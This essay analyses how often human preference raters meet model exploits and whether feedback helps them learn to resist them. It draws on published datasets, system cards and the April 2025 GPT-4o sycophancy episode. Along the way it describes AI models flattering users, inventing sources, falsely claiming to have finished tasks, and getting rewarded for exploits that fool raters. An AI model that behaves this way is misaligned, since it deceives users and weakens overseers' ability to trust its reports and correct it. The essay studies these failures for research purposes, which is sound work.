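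The rater's task can also differ between comparisons. In Anthropic's project, about 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe came from adversarial testing, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then chose the more harmful of the two. A worker who spent a month on this learned a lot about how the model misbehaves but got little practice at noticing when a reply only seemed helpful.

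In the last phase of Anthropic's project, which lasted about five weeks, the team also updated the models roughly once a week. A worker who stayed throughout would have seen several versions for about a week each. If an exploit remained after every update, the worker's comparisons from all five weeks count towards N, but if one update removed it, only the comparisons before that update count.

HelpSteer3 had the opposite problem because its answers came from 17 models, with a different model writing each answer in a pair. If the team used all 17 equally, each model wrote an answer in about 12% of the pairs. A rater who made 19 to 32 judgments would have seen an answer from each model only two to four times. That is too few to learn one model's habits, although a habit that all 17 share would appear more often.

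### When one task takes hours

The move towards professional raters also reduces N. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science and mathematics questions and work experience for software questions. Other buyers pay specialists for tasks that take hours, like those on Katya's first project. A professional who spends three hours on each task completes about ten in a 29-hour week, and fewer than 60 in a six-week contract.

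Professionals may still learn more from one three-hour task than from dozens of short ones, because they have time to check every source and find mistakes that a quick comparison would miss. They also have years of training in their field, but that training covers the errors people make in law or medicine, and the way an AI model hides an error may be new to them. If raters need to see the same trick repeatedly to resist it, ten tasks a week give them few chances.

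Long tasks also make it less clear what to count. A lawyer who writes 20 criteria for one answer could be counted as making one judgment or 20. For N, it is one, because all 20 criteria concern the same question and the same few answers. If an exploit doesn't appear in those answers, writing the criteria gives the lawyer no practice with it.

### The example rater

An example rater helps turn these figures into a count of corrected exposures. The rater is a paid generalist who makes 12 comparisons an hour for 29 hours a week, or 348 a week. The hours match the median in the AWU-CWA survey. The pace is an assumption, but published times give some idea of whether it is realistic.

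WebGPT comparisons took about ten minutes each, or six an hour. They were unusually demanding because contractors sometimes also had to rate how well the references supported each claim in an answer. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged one answer at a time instead of comparing answers, and spent about three minutes on each reading answer (roughly 20 an hour) and nine on each program (roughly 7 an hour). Raters in *ComPO* (2024) were faster, taking between 3 and 20 minutes for a batch of ten short items, or 30 to 200 items an hour.

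Reading time also suggests that 12 comparisons an hour is a plausible pace for a rater who reads everything once and looks nothing up. In HelpSteer3, the conversation before the answers averages 2,638 characters and each of the two answers averages 1,695. The total is about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 English words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At 12 comparisons an hour, the rater has five minutes for each, which leaves one minute to choose and write any required short justification. A rater who checked even one source per comparison would be slower.

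Time pressure could make raters work faster. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for their tasks felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. The weekly total could also be lower if raters spend paid time waiting for tasks. The example rater would make 312 comparisons a week if three of the 29 paid hours were spent waiting, and 252 if eight were.

The table shows how many comparisons a rater makes over different lengths of stay, assuming they do no other work. The slower pace is that of the WebGPT contractors.

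| Time on the task | At 12 an hour | At 6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 139 | 70 |
| One week | 348 | 174 |
| Six weeks | 2,088 | 1,044 |
| Six months | 9,048 | 4,524 |
| One year | 18,096 | 9,048 |

In six weeks at the faster pace, the example rater would make more comparisons than the average rater in any of the published projects. The rater would need at least 15 weeks to match the five busiest workers on the Reddit summaries, and between four and five months to match the core of Anthropic's workforce. The example is therefore fairly generous to the view that raters learn. Most people in the newer public datasets made fewer comparisons in total than this rater makes in a day.

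These totals are upper limits on N for any one exploit. On a six-week contract, N is 2,088 for an exploit that lasts throughout, such as a preference for long answers that every version of the model shares. N is 348 for an exploit that appears in only one weekly version.

An Arena user who casts three votes makes as many comparisons in total as the example rater makes in 15 minutes. K can't be higher than three for that user, even if every pair contains the same exploit and somebody explains every mistake. If such users learn to resist exploits, they must learn it elsewhere, for instance by using AI models in their own work.

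## How often the same exploit comes back

A rater who makes thousands of comparisons may still see a particular exploit only a few times. The number of exposures is N × p, where N is the number of comparisons the rater makes while the models still produce the exploit, and p is the share of those comparisons that contain it.

Most studies report how often a feature appears in single answers, but raters compare two. If a feature appears in 9% of answers and answers are paired at random, about 17% of pairs contain it at least once. Two answers to the same prompt tend to share faults, so the true figure is probably between 9% and 17%. For a very common feature, the share of pairs in which only one answer has it matters more, because a rater can't choose against a feature that both answers have. With random pairing, a feature found in half of all answers appears in only one answer in 50% of pairs,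 compared with 11% for a feature found in 94% of answers.

### Measured rates

**Flattery.** Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to look for excessive agreement and praise in conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of all conversations asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. That is about 0.5% of all conversations, not counting any flattery outside personal guidance. The rate was 25% for guidance about relationships and 38% for spirituality. If each conversation supplied one comparison, the example rater would see this kind of flattery about twice a week on Claude's ordinary mix of conversations, and 87 times a week on a project about relationships.

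The rate also depends on what counts as flattery. Naveed and Fain tested two versions of an assistant that they had instructed to flatter. Both validated the user in 94% of answers, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem in only 59% and 72%. Even the version instructed to put accuracy first validated the user half the time. Some of the validation was presumably deserved, so the 94% figure overstates how often the exploit occurred.

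**Invented sources.** Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and looked them up in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the references had no confirmed match. In a spot check, about one in ten of the unmatched references were real, so the true rates of invention are slightly lower. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

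These rates are per reference, so an answer with several references is more likely to contain an invented one. With five references and an 11.4% chance of inventing each, 45% of answers would contain at least one. But when Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the models gave any. A rater whose prompts never ask for sources may therefore never see this exploit.

Models invent fewer references when they can search the web, but they still invent some. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), eight models with web search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. Two research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7%. The worse agent cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report.

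**False accounts of work done.** Models sometimes misdescribe what they did, for example by claiming to have finished a task they didn't finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often a monitor that read the models' private reasoning flagged such deception. In conversations typical of ordinary use, it flagged about 4.8% of answers by o3, an older model, and 2.1% by gpt-5-thinking. When testers removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, so this exploit also depends heavily on the prompts.

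**Formatting.** *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of p. The researchers analysed seven preference datasets, training a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, then measuring how each difference affected the choice. In 45% of Arena pairs, the answers differed in their use of headings, lists and bold type. This formatting raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points after allowing for length. The other features they highlight appeared in 4% to 24% of pairs.

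Most of those features aren't exploits. A refusal, for example, may be the right answer. Claiming to be able to generate images might be an exploit. This claim appeared in 9% of Arena pairs and lowered the chance of winning by only 3 points. The team left out questions with objectively correct answers, so we can infer little about mathematics or code from these rates.

### When a second instance counts as the same

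Counting every flattering answer as the same exploit assumes that raters learn to recognize flattery in general. A rater who has learned to distrust the words "great question" may still miss flattery that is worded differently. In the conversations that Anthropic studied, Claude sometimes agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong, and sometimes helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. In another case, it gushed over a user who asked it to estimate their intelligence from their writing. These answers all tell users what they want to hear, but they share little wording.

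It may also matter who is being flattered, since a rater who easily spots flattery of a stranger may still enjoy receiving it. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

A rater can check for invented sources in any subject by looking up every reference, but one who judges by appearance needs cues that carry over from one case to the next. Some such cues seem to exist. Naser trained a simple classifier on the text of references alone and tested it on models whose references it hadn't seen in training. Given one invented and one real reference, it would rank the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. However, the classifier learned from references labelled as real or invented, and a rater working without correction has no such labels.

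Training can also weaken the cues that raters already use. When Wen and colleagues compared programs a model wrote before and after RLHF, the later ones contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. The reading-comprehension model's arguments for wrong answers contained selective quotations and subtle causal errors as well as invented evidence. A rater who had learned to check quotations would catch some of these arguments but not others.

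A feature can stop being an exploit when a rater moves to another project. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Arena and less likely to win in Anthropic's early data.

No study seems to have tested whether raters who learn to catch one form of an exploit also catch another. If they don't, exposures have to be counted separately for each form. A rater who encountered flattery 42 times, spread evenly over three forms, would have seen each form 14 times.

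### How new versions change what raters see

Raters compare answers from models still in training, so each round of retraining can change what they see. Meta gathered preference data for Llama 2 (2023) in weekly batches and retrained the model along the way. Data vendors still deliver weekly, and in the six-week contract that Lambert describes, the buyer hopes to see the model improving by week four or five. If the buyer then has the raters compare the improved model's answers, they will be judging a different model before the contract ends.

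Public releases are less frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, in about a year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, 11 weeks later. Users therefore have longer with each version than raters on a weekly cycle do, though most users judge far fewer answers.

Retraining can also change which exploits succeed. Suppose a model answers a prompt in a plain, flattering or confident style, each a third of the time. All three styles are equally good, but the raters' weaknesses add 0.12 to the flattering style's score and 0.06 to the confident style's. The second row shows the resulting shares for a penalty strength of 0.1, calculated with the rule that earlier raised flattery from 50% to 77%.

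| | Plain | Flattering | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Raters favor both exploits | 16% | 54% | 30% |
| Raters have learned to ignore flattery | 26% | 26% | 48% |

The last row assumes that developers retrain from the same starting model once raters have stopped favoring flattery. The confident style then becomes the most common exploit, even though raters like it no more than before.

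An exploit can persist after current raters reject it. Developers commonly combine several preference datasets, as Movva and colleagues note, so older comparisons can keep rewarding the exploit. A model can also keep a habit after the reward for it is gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that happened to favor such metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

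OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. By then, answers containing them had entered OpenAI's training examples. The habit had lasted at least five months and several versions.

The goblin mentions also came mostly from one personality, Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. A rater working on another personality would have seen very few. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal and doesn't report that human raters preferred it, so the case is better evidence of how long a model's habits last than of how raters are fooled.

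### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a strong form of an exploit can last only briefly. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

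Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early view in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. Some users therefore had the sycophantic version for about five days.

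Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, published the same week as the longer one, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

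The testers' reaction somewhat supports the idea that familiarity helps. They were experienced model designers who spent a lot of time with each new version, and some noticed a problem that hadn't shown up in the user ratings. But they also knew OpenAI's written principles for the model well, and the company doesn't say how many testers objected. Not all users were fooled either, since their feedback after release was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it changed its mind.

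While this version was available, the example rater could have compared its answers at most 348 times, one week's total. Milder sycophancy lasted longer. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, early tests on real traffic showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. GPT-4o must therefore still have been noticeably sycophantic months after the April version was gone. A rater who had learned to recognise sycophancy in general could have used that skill all summer, whereas recognising only the extreme April style would have been of little use.

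### Counting the example rater's exposures

Suppose an exploit appears in 3% of comparisons and lasts four weeks. The example rater makes 1,392 comparisons in that time and sees the exploit about 42 times, or once every 33 comparisons, which is nearly three hours of work. Arena users who cast three votes average 0.09 exposures, and 91% of them never see the exploit.

An exploit that appears only with certain prompts could plausibly show up in 3% of comparisons. If 5% of prompts ask for references, and each of the two answers independently has a 45% chance of containing an invented reference, then about 3.5% of comparisons contain at least one.

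The next table varies the share, as well as how many weeks the rater works while the exploit is still appearing. The lowest share is close to the rate of flattery in personal guidance across all Claude conversations. The two highest match the flattery rate in relationship advice and how often formatting separates Arena answers.

| Share of comparisons | 1 week | 4 weeks | 11 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
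| 0.5% | 2 | 7 | 19 | 45 |
| 3% | 10 | 42 | 115 | 271 |
| 25% | 87 | 348 | 957 | 2,262 |
| 45% | 157 | 626 | 1,723 | 4,072 |

Raters who stay longer see an exploit more often only while it lasts. If it disappears after four weeks, a rater who stays for a year sees it 42 times, the same as one who leaves after those four weeks. A rater who joins halfway through the four weeks sees it 21 times. The year-long rater may also see a dozen other exploits, but practice with those helps with this one only if the lessons carry over.

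These counts also include every instance shown to raters. Raters will miss some, especially those of rare exploits, so they will notice fewer than 42.

A large group of raters can see an exploit many times in total while each rater sees it almost never. If an exploit appeared in 3% of the roughly 1.8 million Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the voters would have seen it about 54,000 times in total, but an average of 0.11 times each. Someone analysing all the votes can find a pattern that no single voter has had a chance to notice.

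### Exploits that last across many models

Some features win raters' approval across models, so a rater keeps getting practice with them when the version changes. Movva and colleagues found that people favored structured formatting over plain paragraphs across datasets with answers from many different models. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 48 points. At the Arena rate of 45%, the example rater would have more than 4,000 exposures in six months, and even a user who casts three votes would expect 1.35. The sceptical premise that any one exploit appears in few comparisons is therefore wrong for features like this.

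It is less clear whether raters' preference for structure is an exploit or only a taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment raters preferred paragraphs, which suggests that people differ in what they find readable.

Raters may like length less than ordinary preference data suggests, since longer answers in that data often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while a reward model's choices correlated positively with it (+0.36).

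People seem able to resist several of these features when nothing else differs between the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may have made it easier to notice. In ordinary training data, where features are mixed together, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Some of the apparent preference for padding may therefore come from reward models amplifying a weak signal, which more practice for raters would do little to fix.

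Models have also kept inventing sources across many versions, so a rater who got into the habit of looking up references in 2023 would still find it useful in 2026. In a 2023 study that Naser cites, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) gives a range of 20% to 91% for experiments published between 2023 and 2025. Newer models aren't always better. In Naser's tests, the rate fell from 45% to 11% between two generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 49% to 57% between two generations of Anthropic's.

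## Whether raters are told when they have been fooled

If an exploit appears in 3% of comparisons for four weeks, the example rater encounters it about 42 times. How much the rater can learn about it from others depends on c, the share of those encounters that somebody corrects. No developer or data vendor seems to publish this figure, so any estimate has to start from how projects check their raters' work. Many of these checks are meant to remove bad data or careless workers, and the rater may never hear the result.

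### What a correction has to contain

Suppose a rater chooses the worse of two answers about tax because it cites a government leaflet that doesn't exist. Feedback on this choice counts as a correction if it meets three requirements. It must be right that the chosen answer was worse. It must arrive while the rater remembers the comparison and can still use the lesson. And it must identify the fault, which here is the invented leaflet.

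*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, gives the standard view in research on expertise, that people gain expertise from experience only if it gives them immediate, accurate feedback, which is possible only when the task itself is predictable. If a comment takes a week to arrive, the example rater will have made another 348 comparisons and seen the same exploit about ten more times. A late comment could still help if it reproduces both answers, but probably not if it only notes that comparison 212 was wrong.

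An episode from Daniel Kahneman's early career suggests why feedback should also name the fault. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt as sure as ever that he understood each candidate. The statistics were accurate, but they didn't show him what he had misread in any one person. Similarly, a rater who hears only that 81% of last month's choices were acceptable doesn't learn what they misjudged in any one comparison.

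### The usual forms of feedback

| Form | Is it valid? | Does it arrive soon? | Does it name the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items (tasks with a known answer) | If whoever wrote the key saw through the exploit | Possibly at once | If the key comes with an explanation |
| Agreement with other raters | If most of them saw through the exploit | Once others have judged the same pair | No |
| Review by a senior rater | If the reviewer saw through the exploit | Hours to weeks later | If the reviewer's comments reach the rater |
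| Acceptance or rejection of work | Only as valid as the check behind it | Often after a whole batch | Rarely |
| Removal from the project | Only as valid as the check behind it | Too late to use on that project | Rarely |

Gold items can meet all three requirements, but only for the faults they contain. If a project draws 100 gold items from ordinary comparisons without deliberately adding exploits, an exploit that occurs in 3% of comparisons would appear about three times.

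A rater learns much less from a rejection. If a buyer rejects a batch of 50 comparisons, one or two of them probably contained the exploit, and the rater has to guess which ones and whether they caused the rejection. Removing raters can improve the pool, as dismissals did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but a rater who is removed has no chance to improve on that project.

Review by an experienced colleague looks more promising, since the reviewer can write down exactly what went wrong. But the same exploit may fool the reviewer. In one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong reading answers after RLHF. A reviewer who did no better would catch about a third of them and confirm the rater's mistake on the rest.

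### When the answer key is wrong

Gold items and agreement scores both reward a rater for matching somebody else's choice. Consider only the items that pair an exploiting answer with a better one. Let a be the chance that the rater chooses the better answer, and w the share of these items on which the key favors the exploiting one. The rater matches the key either when both are right or when both are wrong, so the expected score is:

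score = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w = w + a(1 − 2w)

A rater who becomes more resistant scores higher when w is below one half and lower when it is above one half.

A resistant rater who chooses the better answer 90% of the time and a susceptible one who does so 40% of the time would score 90% and 40% against a perfect answer key. If the key is wrong on a fifth of the items, they score 74% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 30. If the key is wrong on 60% of the items, the susceptible rater scores higher, with 52% against 42%. The same arithmetic applies to scores based on agreement with other raters, with the share of those raters who choose the exploiting answer replacing the key's error rate.

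The formula assumes that the key's errors are independent of the rater's. But the most convincing exploits probably fool both the key's writers and the susceptible rater, which would raise that rater's score further.

A wrong answer key can do more harm when it comes with an explanation. A rater who looked up the leaflet and rejected the answer might receive a note praising the rejected answer as better sourced. Although this feedback is prompt and gives a reason, it teaches the rater to fall for the exploit.

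It is hard to establish how often keys are wrong. In Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, researchers on the team agreed with one another 73% of the time. If they made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a key written by one researcher would be wrong about one time in six. This estimate doesn't measure how often exploits fooled the researchers, because an exploit that fools everyone produces agreement.

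Key writers can do better than this by taking more time. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons that Stiennon's team discussed among themselves. A key writer can also look up the leaflet. So a careful key is probably valid for most exploits that checking can expose, and less reliable for those that depend on tone.

Resisting exploits also lowers a rater's overall score only slightly. If exploits appear in 3% of gold items and the answer key is wrong on 60% of those, a rater who goes from susceptible to resistant loses 0.3 points in total. Nobody would dismiss a rater over a change that small, or notice from it that the rater had improved.

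### Close supervision in early projects

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their contractors closely because contractors on an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor. New contractors began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. This feedback met all three requirements whenever the researchers were right.

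Supervision continued after training. Between 10 and 20% of each contractor's questions came from a pool that others also answered, and the researchers could show contractors the cases on which they disagreed. The team ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. According to the written instructions, contractors would learn the difficult trade-offs through practice and feedback.

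If the example rater worked under this system, four to eight of the 42 exposures would fall in the shared pool. Fewer of these would lead to a correction, because only disagreements are discussed.

The contractors ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Feedback may have helped, but the team's hiring and firing may have too. Leaving out the workers with poorer agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate. Their judgments may have been better than their agreement scores implied, or the loss of data may have cancelled the benefit of removing them.

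For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put more effort into choosing raters beforehand. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, aiming for at least 75% agreement on the flags. This screening selects people who already judge as the researchers do, so it adds nothing to c. It also didn't produce a more uniform group, since the screened contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate group who hadn't taken the test.

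Researchers answered the InstructGPT contractors' questions in a chat room and gave feedback while revising the instructions. In a voluntary survey, the 19 contractors who responded generally appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. This much communication was possible with about 40 contractors, but would be much harder with thousands.

### What contractors hear today

Two articles from September 2026 describe the much larger workforce behind ChatGPT. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations and rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. Internal documents show the contractors training the model to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

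Telling raters to look out for sycophancy doesn't increase c, but it could help more than several corrections. The practice is also old. In their instructions for final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues warned contractors about rambling answers and made-up details, and told them that a good answer should reject any false premise in the question.

Experienced raters might help to write such warnings. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents, identified the signs they were using and built a training program for new nurses. But blood tests could eventually show whether the nurses were right. Raters who never find out whether their judgments were right may have less to teach.

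*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that the contractors' projects can include more than ten thousand people, some of whom review the others' work. The reviewers' instructions forbid them to use AI when they write feedback, so at least some reviewers evidently do write it. It is unknown how often they do so, or how much of the feedback explains a mistaken judgment.

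The same instructions include the rule "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," which concerns raters who may be using AI tools to do their own work. Its stated purpose is to stop people from hiding the signs, which include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. The rule is not evidence that reviewers keep quiet when a rater approves a flattering or false answer.

If a reviewer explains why a rater's answer to a gold item was wrong, the rater learns that the item was a test and can warn others in a shared chat. A project that wants to reuse its gold items therefore has a reason not to explain raters' mistakes on them.

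Raters seem to be removed quickly and told little about why. One contractor who had used AI showed Cox a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another, who has trained models for several companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Someone who does this can't learn from corrections, and reviewers would presumably notice if they checked most choices. One person's account doesn't show how common such sabotage is.

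Raters can also miss out on feedback because their project ends. 凤凰网 reports that Katya's tasks for Mercor went to other workers for review, but her first project ended so quickly that a reviewer's advice would have had to come almost immediately for her to use it there. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. For her next job, she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and an introductory video call. Most workers in the Communications Workers of America survey also reported getting tasks without adequate training. The survey report lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work.

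### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind environments, in which people receive accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones, in which feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015) quotes his two examples in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*. A meteorologist who forecasts rain soon finds out whether it rained. An emergency physician may know just as much, but often doesn't find out how patients fare after they leave.

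A later version of the idea compares the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they have learned. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes an abstract in which an environment is kind when the information in the two settings closely matches. Gold items can fail to provide this match even if their answer key is perfect. If they contain only obvious faults, such as an answer to the wrong question, raters get excellent feedback on those faults but none on subtle ones. Training raters on answers from last month's model may also prepare them poorly for the exploits used by this month's model.

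Klein had studied the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman its failures, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires a predictable environment and an opportunity to learn its regularities. An environment is predictable, in their sense, when the signs a person can observe have a stable relation to what happens. Medicine and firefighting meet this condition fairly well, but forecasting the price of an individual stock doesn't. A good opportunity to learn includes long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

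Preference rating partly meets the condition of predictability. Padding, flattery and invented references have recognisable features, but hidden bugs may give a rater no signs, and training can change the signs of any exploit. This uncertainty doesn't make the task hopeless. Kahneman and Klein count poker as both uncertain and highly predictable in their sense, because good moves reliably improve a player's chances.

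The lack of opportunity to learn is a bigger problem. Fire commanders see whether the fire spreads, but raters move on to the next pair of answers without finding out whether they chose well. Ordinary users sometimes get more feedback because they see the results of following the advice. Someone who follows a wrong answer about tax may hear from the tax office, though probably months later and without connecting the letter to the thumbs-up they gave. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, but not whether the voter chose the better answer.

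Long practice may matter less for raters than for the experts Kahneman and Klein discuss. Chess masters need about a decade to learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, but a rater needs to learn only one or a handful to resist a single exploit, so a few good corrections might be enough. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can't tell from their confidence whether their judgment is accurate, so a rater who gets no corrections can't make up for that by introspection.

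Raters can make their own environment kinder by looking things up. If a rater is about to choose the answer with the leaflet, but searches for the leaflet and finds nothing, the rater gets a valid, immediate and specific correction. But at 12 comparisons an hour, the example rater has about a minute left for each one after reading, so each search uses time that the project may not have allowed for.

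### Whether a preference can be wrong

All of this assumes that a rater's choice can be a mistake. A skeptic might object that a preference is a fact about the rater, so no reviewer can show that a rater who prefers answer A really prefers B.

On a paid project, though, the rater usually has to apply somebody else's standard. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. A contractor who chose a very useful answer with a false detail could have been right in the first phase and wrong in the second, even if their personal tastes hadn't changed. A reviewer can therefore correct the choice without claiming to know what the contractor likes.

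Some choices also don't express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from answers given without an opinion, preferences made up on the spot, and measurement failures. They examined 14 pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of harmful content. Every pair received clearly inconsistent scores from at least one annotator, and 91% of the annotators were inconsistent at least once. The inconsistent scores differed by an average of 42 points. When judgments are this unstable, a reviewer can explain the standard to a rater, but the rater has no settled opinion to correct.

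Other raters are consistent but answer a different question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the items won't reveal this, because both people will give stable answers. The useful feedback for these raters is a clearer instruction.

An exploit is different because the rater chooses based on a mistake about the answers, such as believing that the leaflet exists. The rater would probably change the choice after learning the truth, so correction is legitimate even for someone who rates purely by taste. The objection does hold for real differences in taste. If a reviewer marks down raters for liking short answers, the raters learn the reviewer's taste and get no better at detecting exploits. Projects like PRISM, which study those differences, have good reason not to correct such choices.

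Valid correction is easiest in software, where a program either runs or fails. 凤凰网 contrasts this with financial analysis and advertising copy, which have no objective test of quality. Developers therefore need human raters most in fields like these, where the raters' mistakes are hardest to correct.

### Counting the example rater's corrections

Suppose a reviewer checks 5% of the example rater's work, and half of the reviews of comparisons containing the exploit tell the rater what was wrong. Then c is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and 42 exposures yield about one corrected exposure. If corrections occur at random, about 35% of raters get none. The 5% and the half are both assumptions, though a 5% review rate seems plausible compared with the 10 to 20% of questions that Stiennon and colleagues shared between contractors.

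The rater might not feel neglected, since reviewers would check about 70 of 1,392 comparisons in four weeks, or 17 a week. But only two of those 70 would contain this exploit, and only one of the two reviews would explain it. On average, the explained comparison would come from about the middle of the four weeks. If the explanation arrived a week later, the rater would encounter the exploit only about ten more times before the four weeks ended.

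Assuming that half of the reviews name the fault is generous. The rater has to have chosen the wrong answer, the reviewer has to notice, and an explanation has to reach the rater. If each happened 80% of the time, all three would happen about half the time. But when a good answer appeared next to an exploiting one, the example rater initially chose wrongly only 23% of the time. Even a reviewer who caught and explained every error would then provide an average of about 0.5 corrected exposures per rater, and 62% of raters would get none.

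The table keeps the more generous assumption and shows the average number of corrected exposures in four weeks, depending on how common the exploit is and how much of the work reviewers check.

| Share of comparisons with the exploit | Exposures | 1% reviewed | 5% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3% | 42 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 348 | 2 | 9 | 35 |
| 45% | 626 | 3 | 16 | 63 |

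Raters may correct themselves more often than reviewers correct them when checking can expose the exploit. If the example rater looked up the sources in 5% of comparisons, those checks alone would reveal invented references in about two of 42 exposures. The rater would also discover them before recording a choice, instead of a week later.

The counts in the bottom two rows are high enough that a rater could plausibly learn from them, provided reviewers treat the feature as a fault. Reviewers could well treat flattery in relationship advice (the 25% case) as a fault if the guidelines mention sycophancy. For formatting (the 45% case), c could be close to zero however much work reviewers check, because many of them like headings and bullet points too.

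## What practice does, with correction and without it

In four weeks, the example rater gets about one corrected exposure to an exploit that appears in 3% of comparisons, and about 41 uncorrected ones. Whether the rater becomes resistant depends on how much people learn from each kind. No experiment seems to have measured this with preference raters. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people try to tell AI text from human text. This is a different skill, but it also relies on subtle cues that most people misread at first, and it is easy to study because researchers know who wrote each text.

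### An answer after every judgment

The closest experiment is in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025). They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of real Czech texts, including blogs, fiction and transcribed speech, and had it continue each one in the same style. They showed 254 native speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the model's continuation and one from the original text. Participants chose the passage they thought a person had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group saw the right answer after every pair, with both passages labelled, while the other saw only a summary of their results at the end.

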